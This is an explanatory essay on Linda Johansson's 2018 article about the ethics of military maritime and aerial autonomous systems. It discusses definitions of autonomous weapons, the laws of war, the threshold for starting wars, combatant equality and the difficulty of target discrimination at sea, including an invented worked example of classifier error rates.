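# Linda Johansson on the ethics of military autonomous systems at sea and in the air

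## What is Johansson's 2018 article about, and what background does it need?

Linda Johansson is a Swedish philosopher who researched robot ethics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Her article "Ethical Aspects of Military Maritime and Aerial Autonomous Systems" appeared in 2018 in the *Journal of Military Ethics* (volume 17, issue 2–3, pages 140–155). It concerns military aircraft and vessels that carry out some or all of their tasks without a person at the controls. Including vessels was somewhat unusual. Two years earlier, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) had complained in *When robots rule the waves* that ethicists focused so much on the well-known aerial drones that they neglected autonomous submersibles and surface ships.

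Going by its title and a one-line description in *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), the article is a reflection on the legal implications of uncrewed systems and on whether autonomy calls for changes to the law of armed conflict. Cools and Maathuis were reviewing research on trust in autonomous weapons. Their database search found 10,354 studies from 2013 to 2023, of which they kept 45, including Johansson's, which they classed as a position paper. They never cite her when they discuss the challenges and opportunities of such weapons. Their description is also not very reliable, because it mentions only aerial vehicles, although the title includes maritime ones, and the same table lists another author's article twice with different aims. Johansson's earlier work is a better guide to how she reasons, though she may have changed her mind by 2018.

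### Johansson's two theses

Johansson began with a licentiate thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency* (2011), written for a Swedish research degree that comes before the doctorate. It consists of two essays with little in common beyond robots. One is about drones, uncrewed aircraft that a person flies remotely. In it, she argues that drones might affect how people interpret the laws of war, and that their use may call for additional rules.

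The other essay, *The Functional Morality of Robots* (Johansson, 2010), disputes the common view that a robot can never bear moral responsibility. Johansson suggests that we should judge whether a human being is a moral agent by how the person behaves and by the reasons the person gives, which show whether he or she understood the situation. She would apply the same criteria to robots. Under her proposal, a robot would count as a moral agent if it passed a moral version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

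Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013), collects seven papers, and the first two bear most directly on the 2018 article. In the first, she sorts the ethical problems of drones against the background of the laws of war. She suggests that those laws are too wide, because what they permit may depend on the reader's moral theory. In the second, she considers more advanced, autonomous robots and suggests that largely replacing human soldiers with them substantially undermines the justification for killing in war. KTH's news item about the thesis, *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, gives a rough version of this argument. A robot is in no danger of losing its life, so perhaps it has no right of self-defence, and Johansson asks whether it has then also lost the right to kill human soldiers.

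Of the other five papers, one is about care robots and the ethics of care, two are about whether robots can be agents or have free will, and two are about how to give advice on technologies that may disrupt society. In the paper on free will, Johansson argues that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial to a robot's agency. Arms negotiators use "autonomy" in a far weaker sense, in which a missile can be autonomous, so anyone who reads her alongside the weapons literature could confuse the two.

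In both military papers, Johansson suggests revising the laws of war or adding to them. *"The Sort of War They Deserve"?* (Banta, 2018), which directly follows her 2018 article in the same issue, compares the current debate about military robots with the debate about air power between the world wars. Moral norms largely failed to constrain air power in the Second World War, which suggests that new rules for military robots might not hold either.

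### Going to war and fighting it

The laws of war have two parts. One part, *jus ad bellum*, governs the decision to go to war. In just war theory, the moral tradition behind it, a state may go to war only if a competent authority decides to, with a just cause such as self-defence and a right intention. The state must also have exhausted the peaceful alternatives, and war must be a proportionate response. A government that sends its navy to seize a neighbour's oil platforms violates these conditions even before any fighting starts.

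The other part, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs the fighting and usually operates separately from the first. A sailor in that aggressor's navy who fires only on enemy warships obeys it, while a gunner on the defending side who shells a fishing port breaks it, even if that side's cause is just.

Uncrewed weapons can raise separate problems about going to war and about how it is fought. In *Is it morally right to use unmanned aerial vehicles (uavs) in war?*, Johansson worries that drones make war seem nearly free of risk to their owners, and so lower the threshold for starting one. This worry is about going to war, and it would remain even if a drone hit only lawful targets for a whole campaign.

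Most of the argument about autonomy, though, concerns the fighting, and two rules in particular. Discrimination is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. A submarine commander may torpedo an enemy frigate but not the passenger ferry passing behind it. (The word has nothing to do here with bias, and many lawyers prefer "distinction".)

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A pilot may bomb an ammunition barge knowing that the blast could injure someone on the quay, but may not kill fifty people there to destroy a single crate of rifles.

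Discrimination and proportionality call for different kinds of judgement. To discriminate, an attacker must tell a warship from a ferry, or a soldier from a fisherman. Proportionality also requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Killing fifty civilians to destroy a crate of rifles is clearly excessive, but the word "excessive" doesn't settle whether an attacker may kill five to destroy a barge that would supply a battalion for a week.

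### Where moral theory comes in

Johansson means this gap when she calls the laws of war too wide. Somebody has to decide what counts as "excessive", and one possible source of an answer is a normative moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right. Philosophers usually sort such theories into three families. Suppose an enemy ammunition ship is anchored beside a village.

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. A consequentialist commander sinks the ship if she expects its shells to kill more people than the explosion will.

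Deontologists judge actions by duties and rights. A deontologist commander refuses to bomb the villagers' houses to frighten the ship into leaving, even if bombing them would save lives overall, because the villagers have a right not to be used that way.

Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. A commander who reasons this way might wait until the villagers have fled, even if this puts her own crew in some danger, because she thinks a brave and humane officer would accept that danger.

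The three theories often lead to the same conclusion, and the existing rules draw on more than one of them. Discrimination looks like a duty, since no military advantage, however large, makes it lawful to target civilians. Proportionality looks more like weighing results. A consequentialist and a deontologist can therefore both accept the rules and still disagree about the barge.

How broad the rules of war are matters more once people start to hand decisions over to machines. One could reply to Johansson that a rule covering every war has to leave room for judgement, and that a narrower rule would be wrong in more cases. That seems right, but only if someone with judgement is there to apply the rule.

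### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

Military systems vary in how much control they hand over to machines, and the MQ-1 Predator, an American drone, can illustrate the whole range. In its ordinary form it is remotely controlled. A person picks the target, and a pilot on the ground flies the aircraft, watches its camera feed and decides whether to release a missile.

If engineers fit a Predator with software that finds and attacks targets, and an operator watches and can call off an attack, the aircraft is under human supervision. If nobody is watching, or nobody could step in, it is fully autonomous. The aircraft looks the same from the outside in all three cases.

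One arrangement can give way to the next without anyone deciding that it should. In the KTH item, Johansson sketches how this could happen. An operator gets two drones to control instead of one, because this saves money. Since people tend to rely on technology and some decisions have to be very quick, it becomes easy for the operator to step out of the decision loop and leave matters to the computer. A human would still be in control on the organisation chart. The phrase "meaningful human control" concerns whether such a person controls anything that matters.

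Sea Hunter is a prototype vessel that the US defence research agency DARPA developed to track submarines with nobody aboard. A person could steer it by radio link, let it choose its own course and step in when needed, or leave it to follow a submarine by itself. Even when it steers itself, it is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not choose anything to attack. Conversely, a crewed aircraft can launch a missile that finds its own target by homing in on whichever enemy radar is transmitting. The classification depends on which task the machine does alone. Johansson's title refers to autonomous systems, not autonomous weapons, and that term ordinarily covers both Sea Hunter and an armed drone.

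### The dispute over definitions

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN convention on conventional weapons, for more than a decade, but they still have no broadly agreed definition of these weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divide the proposed definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one, and criticize both.

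On the standard view, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all define it in roughly this way, despite their different aims. The US definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so the supervised Predator already counts as autonomous.

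Lundgren and Wood mainly object that this definition is too broad. It includes landmines, as well as missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles, some of which have existed for decades. Taken literally, it could even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and "engages" them with propaganda. They also point out that it includes combat dogs and excludes broken weapons. Those last two problems are drafting slips that a few extra words would fix. The breadth is harder to fix, because a rule that makes sense for a missile-armed drone may not make sense for a landmine.

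In 2026 the UN expert group agreed on wording for a narrower class, *lethal* autonomous weapons. It covers weapons capable of finding, choosing and fatally attacking a target without an operator stepping in. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad because it could include missile interceptors. An interceptor is aimed at an object, but it is also "capable of" a lethal engagement because its debris can fall on a town and kill people.

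Other definitions are stricter. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent and direction. This allowed it to say, truthfully but not very informatively, that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the definition. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more careful one. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, may also be able to change the rules by which it does so, and is deployed to use physical force against a physical target.

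Several of Lundgren and Wood's objections to this seem right. The requirement of physical force leaves out electronic and cyber attacks, which matter a great deal in modern war. The condition about the purpose of deployment oddly implies that a missile-armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight is not an autonomous weapon until its supervisors switch it to strike mode in mid-air.

They also object to the word "agent", because they think an agent must be able to take responsibility for its choices, and only machines from science fiction could do that. Johansson would presumably use a different criterion, since on her account whether a robot is an agent depends on how it behaves and what reasons it can give.

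Their most serious charge is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes all autonomous weapons illegal, because states must review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and nobody could properly test a weapon that might reprogram itself after deployment. But this overstates what Taddeo and Blanchard wrote. Their definition allows for weapons that can change their own rules, but requires only that a weapon can change its internal states. A guided missile does that whenever its computer updates the target's estimated position, and nobody thinks that makes it unlawful.

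Lundgren and Wood propose to stop looking for a single definition. They keep the standard view as a base, limit it to machines, add "if properly functioning", and let each user attach further conditions to suit a purpose, such as writing a treaty or a technical manual. This is sensible for drafting, but two people can still use the same term for different sets of weapons, so readers have to check which set an author means.

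The choice of definition makes a large difference to the question of whether autonomy strains the laws of war. If landmines are autonomous weapons, then sea mines are too, by the same reasoning, and states have had a treaty on those since 1907. In that case the law has governed autonomous weapons at sea for more than a century, well or badly, and anyone who calls for new rules has to explain what has changed. Under the British definition of 2017, the question was about weapons that Britain said it did not have.

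## Which of Johansson's arguments about drones carry over to autonomous systems?

Johansson made three arguments about uncrewed weapons before 2018. In *Is it morally right to use unmanned aerial vehicles (uavs) in war?* (2011), she argued that drones may determine how people interpret the laws of war, and that they make wars easier to start. In her doctoral thesis, she argued that armies weaken their justification for killing when they replace most of their soldiers with robots.

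In all three cases she concludes that the laws of war need changing. The 2018 article apparently takes up the same question for autonomous systems. Her earlier arguments may not all carry over, though, because some depend on nobody being aboard the weapon and others on nobody being in control of it.

### How drones could settle what the law means

The argument about interpretation starts from the gap that words like "excessive" leave for moral theories to fill. Johansson then adds her most distinctive premise, that drones may determine which theory prevails, and may do so more than any other weapon. (In *Robots and Moral Agency* she says only that drones "might affect" interpretation.)

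An invented example shows how the theories can lead to different conclusions. A commander wants to destroy a missile store in a coastal town. A drone strike would probably kill three civilians and none of the commander's soldiers, while a ground raid would probably kill one civilian and four soldiers. The two attacks are equally likely to succeed and would kill the same number of enemy troops.

If all deaths count equally, the strike is better because it results in three deaths instead of five. But perhaps civilians have a right not to be killed that soldiers partly give up by fighting. If that right has priority, the raid is better because it kills one civilian instead of three.

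One could also take a position in between and count a civilian's death as *w* times as bad as an attacking soldier's. The total harm is then 3*w* for the strike and *w* + 4 for the raid, and these are equal when *w* is 2. Anyone who thinks a civilian's death is more than twice as bad as a soldier's should choose the raid.

The law doesn't specify a value for *w*, so both attacks could be proportionate if the missiles matter enough. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. *Bombs, Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts it among the articles most relevant to autonomous weapons. But "feasible" is about as open as "excessive", so it is unclear whether a raid is feasible if four soldiers would die in it.

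Drones presumably matter here because the question comes up so often with them. A state that owns drones can nearly always choose an attack that doesn't endanger its own people. If it makes that choice every time, calls it lawful and meets little protest, its practice may gradually become the accepted standard for what is "feasible".

This is plausible, but "more than any other weapon" seems too strong. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots bombed mostly from high altitude to stay clear of air defences, and the alliance lost nobody in combat. NATO faced the same choice between its pilots' safety and that of civilians. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, treats "risk-free" American warfare, including casualty-averse tactics as well as machines, as a challenge to the laws of war in general.

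Courts can also push the law towards one reading. In *Rights, Wrongs and Drones*, Lee discusses a June 2013 judgment in which the UK Supreme Court applied the European Convention on Human Rights to British combat operations. If soldiers can invoke those rights against the state that sends them to fight, a British commander has a new reason to prefer the strike, whatever weapons the army owns.

Deontology and consequentialism sometimes agree. Hall argues that asymmetric drone warfare is unjust on both deontological and utilitarian grounds (utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism). But Johansson's argument only requires the theories to disagree in some important cases, and the missile store example shows that they can.

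### Does autonomy make the law more ambiguous?

If the drone over the missile store were autonomous, the commander would face the same numbers. To that extent, the ambiguity carries over to autonomous systems, and autonomy does not add to it.

Autonomy does change who decides how much a civilian's life should count, and when. Pilots may each have a different rough idea of the right weight, and a pilot can change her mind when she sees the street. If a machine does the weighing, somebody has to give it a value for *w* beforehand, or train it in a way that produces one without anyone having chosen it. Every copy will then apply the same value, so an error in it can lead to the same bad decision across a fleet, not just one bad decision by one pilot.

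Nobody currently knows how to write such a setting well. Cools and Maathuis report that most attempts to translate the laws of war into software have failed, that no practical method reproduces the judgement involved in proportionality, and that ethicists don't agree on which moral theory a machine should apply. Johansson's premise about moral theory therefore seems more important for autonomous weapons than for the drones she wrote about. But the commander can easily avoid the problem by doing the weighing before launch and allowing the machine to attack only the missile store, so the machine doesn't need a moral theory.

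Uncrewed weapons can also remove the ambiguity. If robots carry out the raid, it kills one civilian and no soldiers, while the strike still kills three civilians, so the consequentialist and the deontologist both choose the raid. They disagreed only because sparing civilians meant losing soldiers. Remotely controlled robots would do just as well unless the enemy can jam their radio links, in which case only autonomous ones would work.

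There are also alternatives to counting lives and ranking civilians first. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend killer robots by asking whether they redistribute the risks of war fairly, rather than by adding up deaths. On a view like this, the drone strike is troubling because it saves four soldiers by adding two civilians to the dead, though the civilians never agreed to take the soldiers' place, while the robot raid shifts no such burden.

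### Do uncrewed weapons make war easier to start?

Johansson argues that drones may lower the threshold for war. Because they spare their owners casualties, war may come to seem "much like a computer game".

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks it is wrong to order people to take a deadly risk if they could achieve the same good end without it. Armies already follow this principle when they send a robot to defuse a bomb. Strawser concludes that they have a duty to use drones if the operation is justified and the drone is no worse than a crewed aircraft at sparing civilians. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses this principle in connection with autonomous weapons, although Strawser was uneasy about extending it to them. Statman (2014),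 in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, also counts the reduced danger to soldiers as a moral gain.

Johansson and Strawser can both be right, because the duty Strawser describes applies to operations that are already justified, while Johansson worries about wars that should never have begun. A captain may have a duty to send an uncrewed boat into a mined harbour, even if her government would never have started the war had it needed to send sailors.

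A lower threshold might even be a good thing. Di Nucci (2017), in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, reports Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu's argument that drones would make humanitarian interventions more likely and more effective. They blame fear of casualties for the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda. Di Nucci replies that one must also count all the other wars that drones would make possible. It is hard to see how anyone could support the general claim that a lower threshold is better without counting those wars.

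Di Nucci's more interesting doubt is whether drones make war likelier because they save their owners' soldiers. Drones may do both without the first causing the second. In May 2013, President Obama defended drones partly by arguing that ground troops would make the United States look like an occupying army. Di Nucci adds that drone operations are harder for journalists to cover and escape some of the procedures that apply to ordinary operations. He even suggests that drones could make war easier while increasing their owner's casualties, if enemies who can't reach any soldiers attack civilians instead.

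Johansson herself noticed one of these other causes, warning in the KTH item that drones make it easier to wage "secret war", with little transparency and few troops. Secrecy, procedure and casualties can be connected, as they were in the Libyan war of 2011. The Obama administration told Congress that its operations, which included strikes by armed Predators, were not "hostilities" requiring congressional approval, partly because American forces were in so little danger. Whatever its effect on public opinion, the low risk removed a legal check and so made the war easier to continue.

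There is also evidence for the opposite view. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The strike would have been much harder to call off if the aircraft had carried a crew. A single case can't settle the matter, but it shows that states may be less willing to fight over the loss of machines, even if they send them into danger more readily.

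Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, criticize the objection as it applies to autonomous weapons. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how a weapon will affect a long series of wars, because each war changes the next. They also argue that people confuse precision, which is a property of a weapon, with proportionality, which depends on the purpose and harms of a particular war. They think the objection also wrongly assumes that war will remain the same kind of thing once such weapons are in use.

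Their first point weakens confident predictions on both sides. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects autonomous weapons to reduce human suffering in war overall. But if these weapons halved the harm done by an average war and tripled the number of wars, total harm would rise by half, and nobody knows either figure. Johansson's claim is more modest, because she can argue that governments are more tempted to go to war when their own forces face less danger without estimating how many wars there will be. The point about precision hardly affects her argument, which concerns the danger to the attackers, however accurate their weapons are.

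Blanchard and Taddeo are right about last resort, the principle that a state must try peaceful means first. A leader who skips negotiations because robots are cheap violates this principle, but the robots don't change what it requires. The lowered threshold for war is therefore a problem of political incentives, and leaders who give in to them already violate just war theory. Johansson's practical proposal still stands, because people often write rules to prevent acts that are already wrong.

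Autonomy probably strengthens the worry. Drones keep pilots out of danger, but taking and holding a town has still required infantry, and the prospect of losing them restrains governments. Robots that could do the infantry's work would weaken that restraint. Cools and Maathuis describe another danger, "first-strike instability", in which each side has a reason to attack first because autonomous weapons are fast, precise and put few people at risk. War would still be dangerous, because an enemy can hit the cities of a government that has no soldiers at the front. An article on E-International Relations discusses the claim that war becomes safe, under the heading "War becomes riskless, never mind Russian nukes".

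### May a machine with no life to lose kill?

The doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, contains a more radical argument. Under the traditional principle of the moral equality of combatants, soldiers on both sides may kill each other, even if one side is fighting for a bad cause. One common explanation is that each soldier threatens enemy soldiers, so each kills in something like self-defence.

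This explanation is what gives force to Johansson's question about robots, which have no life to defend.

Part of this problem already arises with drones. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no immediate danger from a gunman in Yemen. Johansson asks whether the enemy may attack such distant operators. If it may, some mutual risk remains, at least in principle. Di Nucci points out how odd this risk would be, since operators can fly deadly missions during working hours and then go home to their families. If the enemy may attack them only while they are on duty, their country has reduced their moral exposure to attack as well as their physical danger. With a fully autonomous fleet, the enemy might have no operators to attack, only the commanders who sent it.

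The obvious reply is that killing can be justified in defence of others. A police officer behind bulletproof glass may shoot a gunman who is about to kill hostages, even though the officer is safe. By the same reasoning, an uncrewed patrol boat could justifiably sink an attacker closing in on a crowded ferry. So the killing is not wrong merely because the machine has no life to lose.

But this reply works better for the defender than for the aggressor. A country under invasion has people for its robots to protect. An aggressor that sends only robots has nobody in danger at the front, and could end any threat it faces by withdrawing them. The defender's robots would then be permitted to kill in defence of others and the aggressor's would not, so moral equality would no longer hold, at least between armies of robots.

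Jeff McMahan and other "revisionist" just war theorists already deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause may kill those who resist them. In their view, people become liable to attack by contributing to an unjust threat, whether or not the defender is personally in danger. Johansson's argument is therefore a much more serious problem for the traditional theory, which the laws of war broadly follow, than for the revisionist one.

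Her question also assumes that the robot does the killing. The question of a right to self-defence doesn't arise for a torpedo, because the submarine's crew kill with it. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), observes that the strongest version of the claim that autonomous weapons disrespect their victims depends on treating the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a means, convention largely determines what respect requires. The underlying difficulty, according to Eggert's *Autonomised harming*, is that our moral framework uses rights and duties to decide when harming is permissible, and machines have neither. For present weapons, it is more sensible to ask what the commander may do. Johansson's question makes more sense for the advanced robots that she thinks could become moral agents, but those robots might also have something to lose.

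Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offer an argument that applies to autonomous weapons but not to remote-controlled ones. They think soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. A commander who hands the decision to a machine breaks this tacit contract, even if the soldier would have died anyway. This explains why a drone pilot's safety and a machine's inability to understand the value of life might be separate moral problems. But a sea mine can't understand that value either, and few people think sailors killed by mines are wronged in this way. To treat the two cases differently, Skerker and colleagues need to show that an autonomous weapon decides in some sense that a mine does not.

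The principle of necessity, which forbids more harm than a military purpose requires, may support Johansson better than self-defence does. A soldier facing a rifle may have to shoot first, but a robot can wait, let itself be hit, and try to disable or capture the person holding the rifle. If robots are as fast, accurate and expendable as their supporters think, they should need to kill less often.

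This argument has limits too. Soldiers may ordinarily kill enemy soldiers who are not threatening anyone at that moment, such as troops asleep in a barracks, and it is disputed how far the law requires them to capture instead. A robot protecting a ferry might not have time to try a less harmful response. But the argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can have rights, and it applies equally to remotely controlled and autonomous robots.

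### What would new rules have to say?

Johansson proposes revising the laws of war or adding to them, but which change is appropriate depends on the argument it is meant to answer. If the problem is that "excessive" and "feasible" are too vague, states could specify how much danger attackers must accept to spare civilians. There would be no reason to limit this rule to drones, since a bomb dropped from a crewed jet would kill the same three civilians near the missile store. Autonomous weapons might need one extra rule, requiring a named commander to approve any value that a machine assigns to civilian lives.

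The threshold for war needs a different kind of rule. Legislatures could require the same approval and disclosure for attacks by uncrewed forces as for sending troops, which would have closed the gap the Obama administration used in Libya. These would mostly be national laws, and they would bind democracies more than other states.

Johansson's case for rules specific to uncrewed weapons is strongest where it concerns killing without risk to the attacker. States could require a machine to disable or capture an enemy when it can do so without endangering anyone else. This would hold robots to a stricter standard than soldiers, which is justified because little is lost when a robot holds its fire. At sea, the rule could work against small boats, since coast guard marksmen already stop smugglers by shooting out their engines, but it would have little effect on the use of torpedoes.

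## Can autonomous systems in the air and at sea pick out lawful targets?

A stricter standard for robots is of little use unless they can tell whom they are facing, and Johansson's 2018 article also depends on this ability. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) report in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* that Johansson assumes war is not necessarily unethical as long as the parties follow the law of armed conflict. On that assumption, a machine that chooses its own targets and can't tell a frigate from a ferry should not be used even in a justified war. They also cite her on rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results overall. A navy that accepts this view should spare the ferry even when sinking it would save lives.

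They also take from Johansson the point that underwater craft often need more autonomy because communicating with them is hard. For their comparison of air, land and sea, they turn instead to Sparrow and Lucas, who expect discrimination to be easiest for machines at sea. Both claims can be true, because an underwater machine has few civilians around it to mistake for targets but also the least opportunity to get human help.

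### How the settings differ

In *When robots rule the waves*, Sparrow and Lucas argue that the high seas have few potential targets, and that radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and laser sensors distinguish fighters from civilians on land. Submarines look like the easiest targets to identify, because few civilian submarines match a military one in size or sound, and those few mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables.

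This advantage shrinks near a coast. Tärnholm and Liwång imagine an armed underwater craft with short-range sensors that spends three weeks in an archipelago without human contact. The area has fishing boats, narrow straits, a demilitarized zone and a neutral country's waters. Even far from land, civilians have no front line to stay behind, and merchant ships and ferries keep sailing through the same water as warships.

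Aircraft that attack other aircraft face conditions somewhat like those at sea, with few objects and good radar, but have much less time. Aircraft that attack people on the ground face all the difficulties of land warfare, such as fighters in civilian clothes.

Surrender also looks different in each setting. A warship can lower its flag or signal with lights. On Faylaka Island in 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an American Pioneer drone, and the operators watching its video feed understood at once that they were surrendering. An aircraft in flight has hardly any accepted way to surrender. The law protects a pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress but not a paratrooper landing to fight, although both appear on camera as people under parachutes.

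### An invented example with a hundred ships

Suppose an area contains 100 ships, of which two are enemy warships and the rest are civilian. An autonomous craft carries classification software that detects 95% of warships and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ships. On average it flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 warships and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 civilian ships, so 1.9 out of 6.8 flagged ships, about 28%, are lawful targets. The manufacturer could truthfully call the craft 95% accurate, but if it fired at every ship it flagged, most of the ships it hit would be civilian.

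The problem is that warships are rare in this area, but a commander can reduce the problem without changing the software. She could warn civilian ships away until only 18 remain. Or a patrol aircraft could identify 90 of the 98 civilian ships beforehand and pass on their positions, leaving eight unidentified. She could also require two sensors with the same error rates to agree before the craft flags a ship.

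| Situation | Warships flagged | Civilian ships flagged | Lawful share of flagged ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area, 98 civilian ships | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| Restricted area, 18 civilian ships | 1.9 | 0.9 | 68% |
| 90 civilian ships already identified, 8 in doubt | 1.9 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Open area, two independent sensors agree | 1.8 | 0.25 | 88% |

These are large improvements, but at 83% about one attack in six would still hit a civilian ship. To reach 95% in the open area with a single sensor, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The figure for two sensors assumes that they make unrelated mistakes. An old naval vessel that now does survey work might look like a warship on radar and sound like one on sonar, in which case the second sensor would add little.

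Declaring a restricted area also doesn't make the ships that stay in it lawful targets. If both warships have gone home, the craft keeps flagging civilian ships, all of which are unlawful targets. A craft that waits for three weeks could easily spend part of that time with no lawful targets in the area, so a commander needs to limit a mission's duration as well as its area.

The law requires an attacker to direct each attack at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* describes the worry that nobody can properly direct an unreliable weapon in this sense, and that such a weapon therefore undermines discrimination. But the classifier is equally good in the first three rows of the table, and its results still range from very poor to fairly good. This supports the argument in *Bombs, Bots and the Principle of Distinction* that the principle of distinction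 governs uses of weapons, and so can limit where and when armies deploy autonomous weapons but can't justify a blanket ban on those that exist or will exist soon. Because results vary this much with the same classifier, a manufacturer's tests also can't establish that a weapon will be lawful wherever a navy sends it.

### What present systems can do

Navies seldom publish the error rates of their target recognition, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the example. Combat has provided little evidence of how well these systems identify targets either. Kaminski, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *The autonomous navy*, suggest that the era of uncrewed surface vessels in naval combat began in 2016, when Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships of the Saudi-led coalition with explosive boats. Those boats were remotely controlled, so people chose the targets. In Ukraine, both sides have used small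 attack drones that can lock onto a target and follow it after jamming cuts the radio link. Typically, though, a pilot has picked the target first, and following a tank is much easier than identifying it as a tank and determining which side it belongs to.

Cools and Maathuis report that AI recognizes objects less well than people do in complex surroundings and is "brittle", meaning it can fail at tasks slightly different from those it was trained for. The studies they reviewed end in 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the comparison with people may be out of date. Brittleness is a more lasting concern in war, because an enemy has good reason to make its ships look different from those in the training data.

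In *Autonoma örlogsfartyg* (late 2025), the Swedish naval officer Eile asked whether a fully autonomous warship would make economic sense. He calculated that removing a crew of 20 would save 540 million kronor in wages over 30 years, but he found no reliable way to price the technology that would replace them. Some of the crew's work, particularly understanding a situation and deciding what to do, might require something like human intelligence. He saw better prospects in simpler craft that had shorter missions or that people controlled or monitored remotely. Eile was writing about costs, not target recognition, but his preference for shorter missions fits the arithmetic above, since they give circumstances less time to change.

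Armed forces have mostly been cautious with autonomous weapons. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross observed in *Autonomous weapon systems* that armed forces had generally used them in highly constrained settings and against objects, such as incoming projectiles, vehicles and ships.

### Recognizing a target and knowing whether to attack it

People do not set a high standard for identifying targets. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was descending while the ship's system recorded it climbing. A machine would not have misread the altitude out of fear. Tärnholm and Liwång also note that a robot's judgement might be better than that of a tired, overwhelmed or vengeful person. Sparrow generally criticises autonomous weapons,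 but in *Robots and respect* he argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in specific restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically allowed.

If the rules exist to protect civilians and a machine makes fewer mistakes than a crew, there seems to be a good reason to use the machine, and perhaps even a duty. But some philosophers think the rules place requirements on the person who decides to kill, so a machine acting without a human will behind the attack can't comply with them, however few mistakes it makes. Johansson's behavioural criteria for robot agency fit the first view better.

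Sparrow and Lucas also object that morality requires perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so it is troubling to justify a weapon merely because it errs less often than the alternative. But human crews aren't perfect either, and choosing them over a machine that makes fewer mistakes would mean more civilian deaths.

A more serious problem is that recognizing an object correctly may not be enough to identify a lawful target. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, points out in *Targeting People* (2019) that detecting a firearm does not make the person holding it a lawful target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. A shepherd, for example, may carry a rifle. The group also warns that such profiles can remove protection from civilian men of "military age". For similar reasons, Lee, in *An Ethics Framework for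 Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects a future armed drone to need different kinds of AI for recognizing people and objects, flying safely and judging proportionality. Doing one of these tasks well is no evidence that a drone can do the others.

The same gap exists at sea, even with a perfect classifier. Greece and Turkey both sail frigates of the German MEKO 200 design, so in a war with one of them, an autonomous craft that identified the design correctly could still attack a neutral ship. It would have to work out nationality from a ship's past movements and present behaviour. Sparrow and Lucas consider restricting autonomous craft to targets that are firing, but this would make the craft far less useful for ambushes or for closing off an area.

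Merchant ships are even harder to judge, because whether a freighter is a lawful target may depend on whether it is carrying troops or wheat, and an uncrewed craft can't easily send anyone aboard to look. A warship may also be so badly damaged that it can neither fight nor signal surrender. Human sailors sometimes recognize this from their general knowledge of ships and of how frightened people behave.

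### Vessel or weapon?

Sparrow and Lucas argue that it matters whether an armed uncrewed craft is a weapon or a vessel, because the two are treated differently when an enemy surrenders. Sinking a warship that surrenders while a torpedo is already on its way is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas it is a war crime for another ship to open fire after the surrender is clear. An officer who launches an uncrewed craft that counts as a weapon therefore does nothing wrong as long as she doesn't know that her targets have surrendered, but a craft that counts as a vessel must be able to detect surrender itself. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that any machine could read, though until all navies fit one, the craft would still have to interpret flags and lights.

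Legal opinion tends to treat the larger autonomous craft as vessels, and remotely controlled ones as extensions of the ship that operates them. Vessels have freedom of navigation on the high seas, but they must keep a proper lookout and avoid collisions. An armed craft that roams underwater could equally be classed as a sophisticated drifting mine, and international law prohibits drifting mines that don't disarm themselves within an hour.

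CAPTOR is an American device moored to the seabed that launches a torpedo when it detects an enemy submarine. It has been in use since 1979 without much protest, but it stays in one place and doesn't threaten surface ships, and Sparrow and Lucas knew of no civilians it had killed. They think craft that roam could keep merchant ships in port even if the risk of a mistaken attack were tiny, because trade depends on crews being willing to sail.

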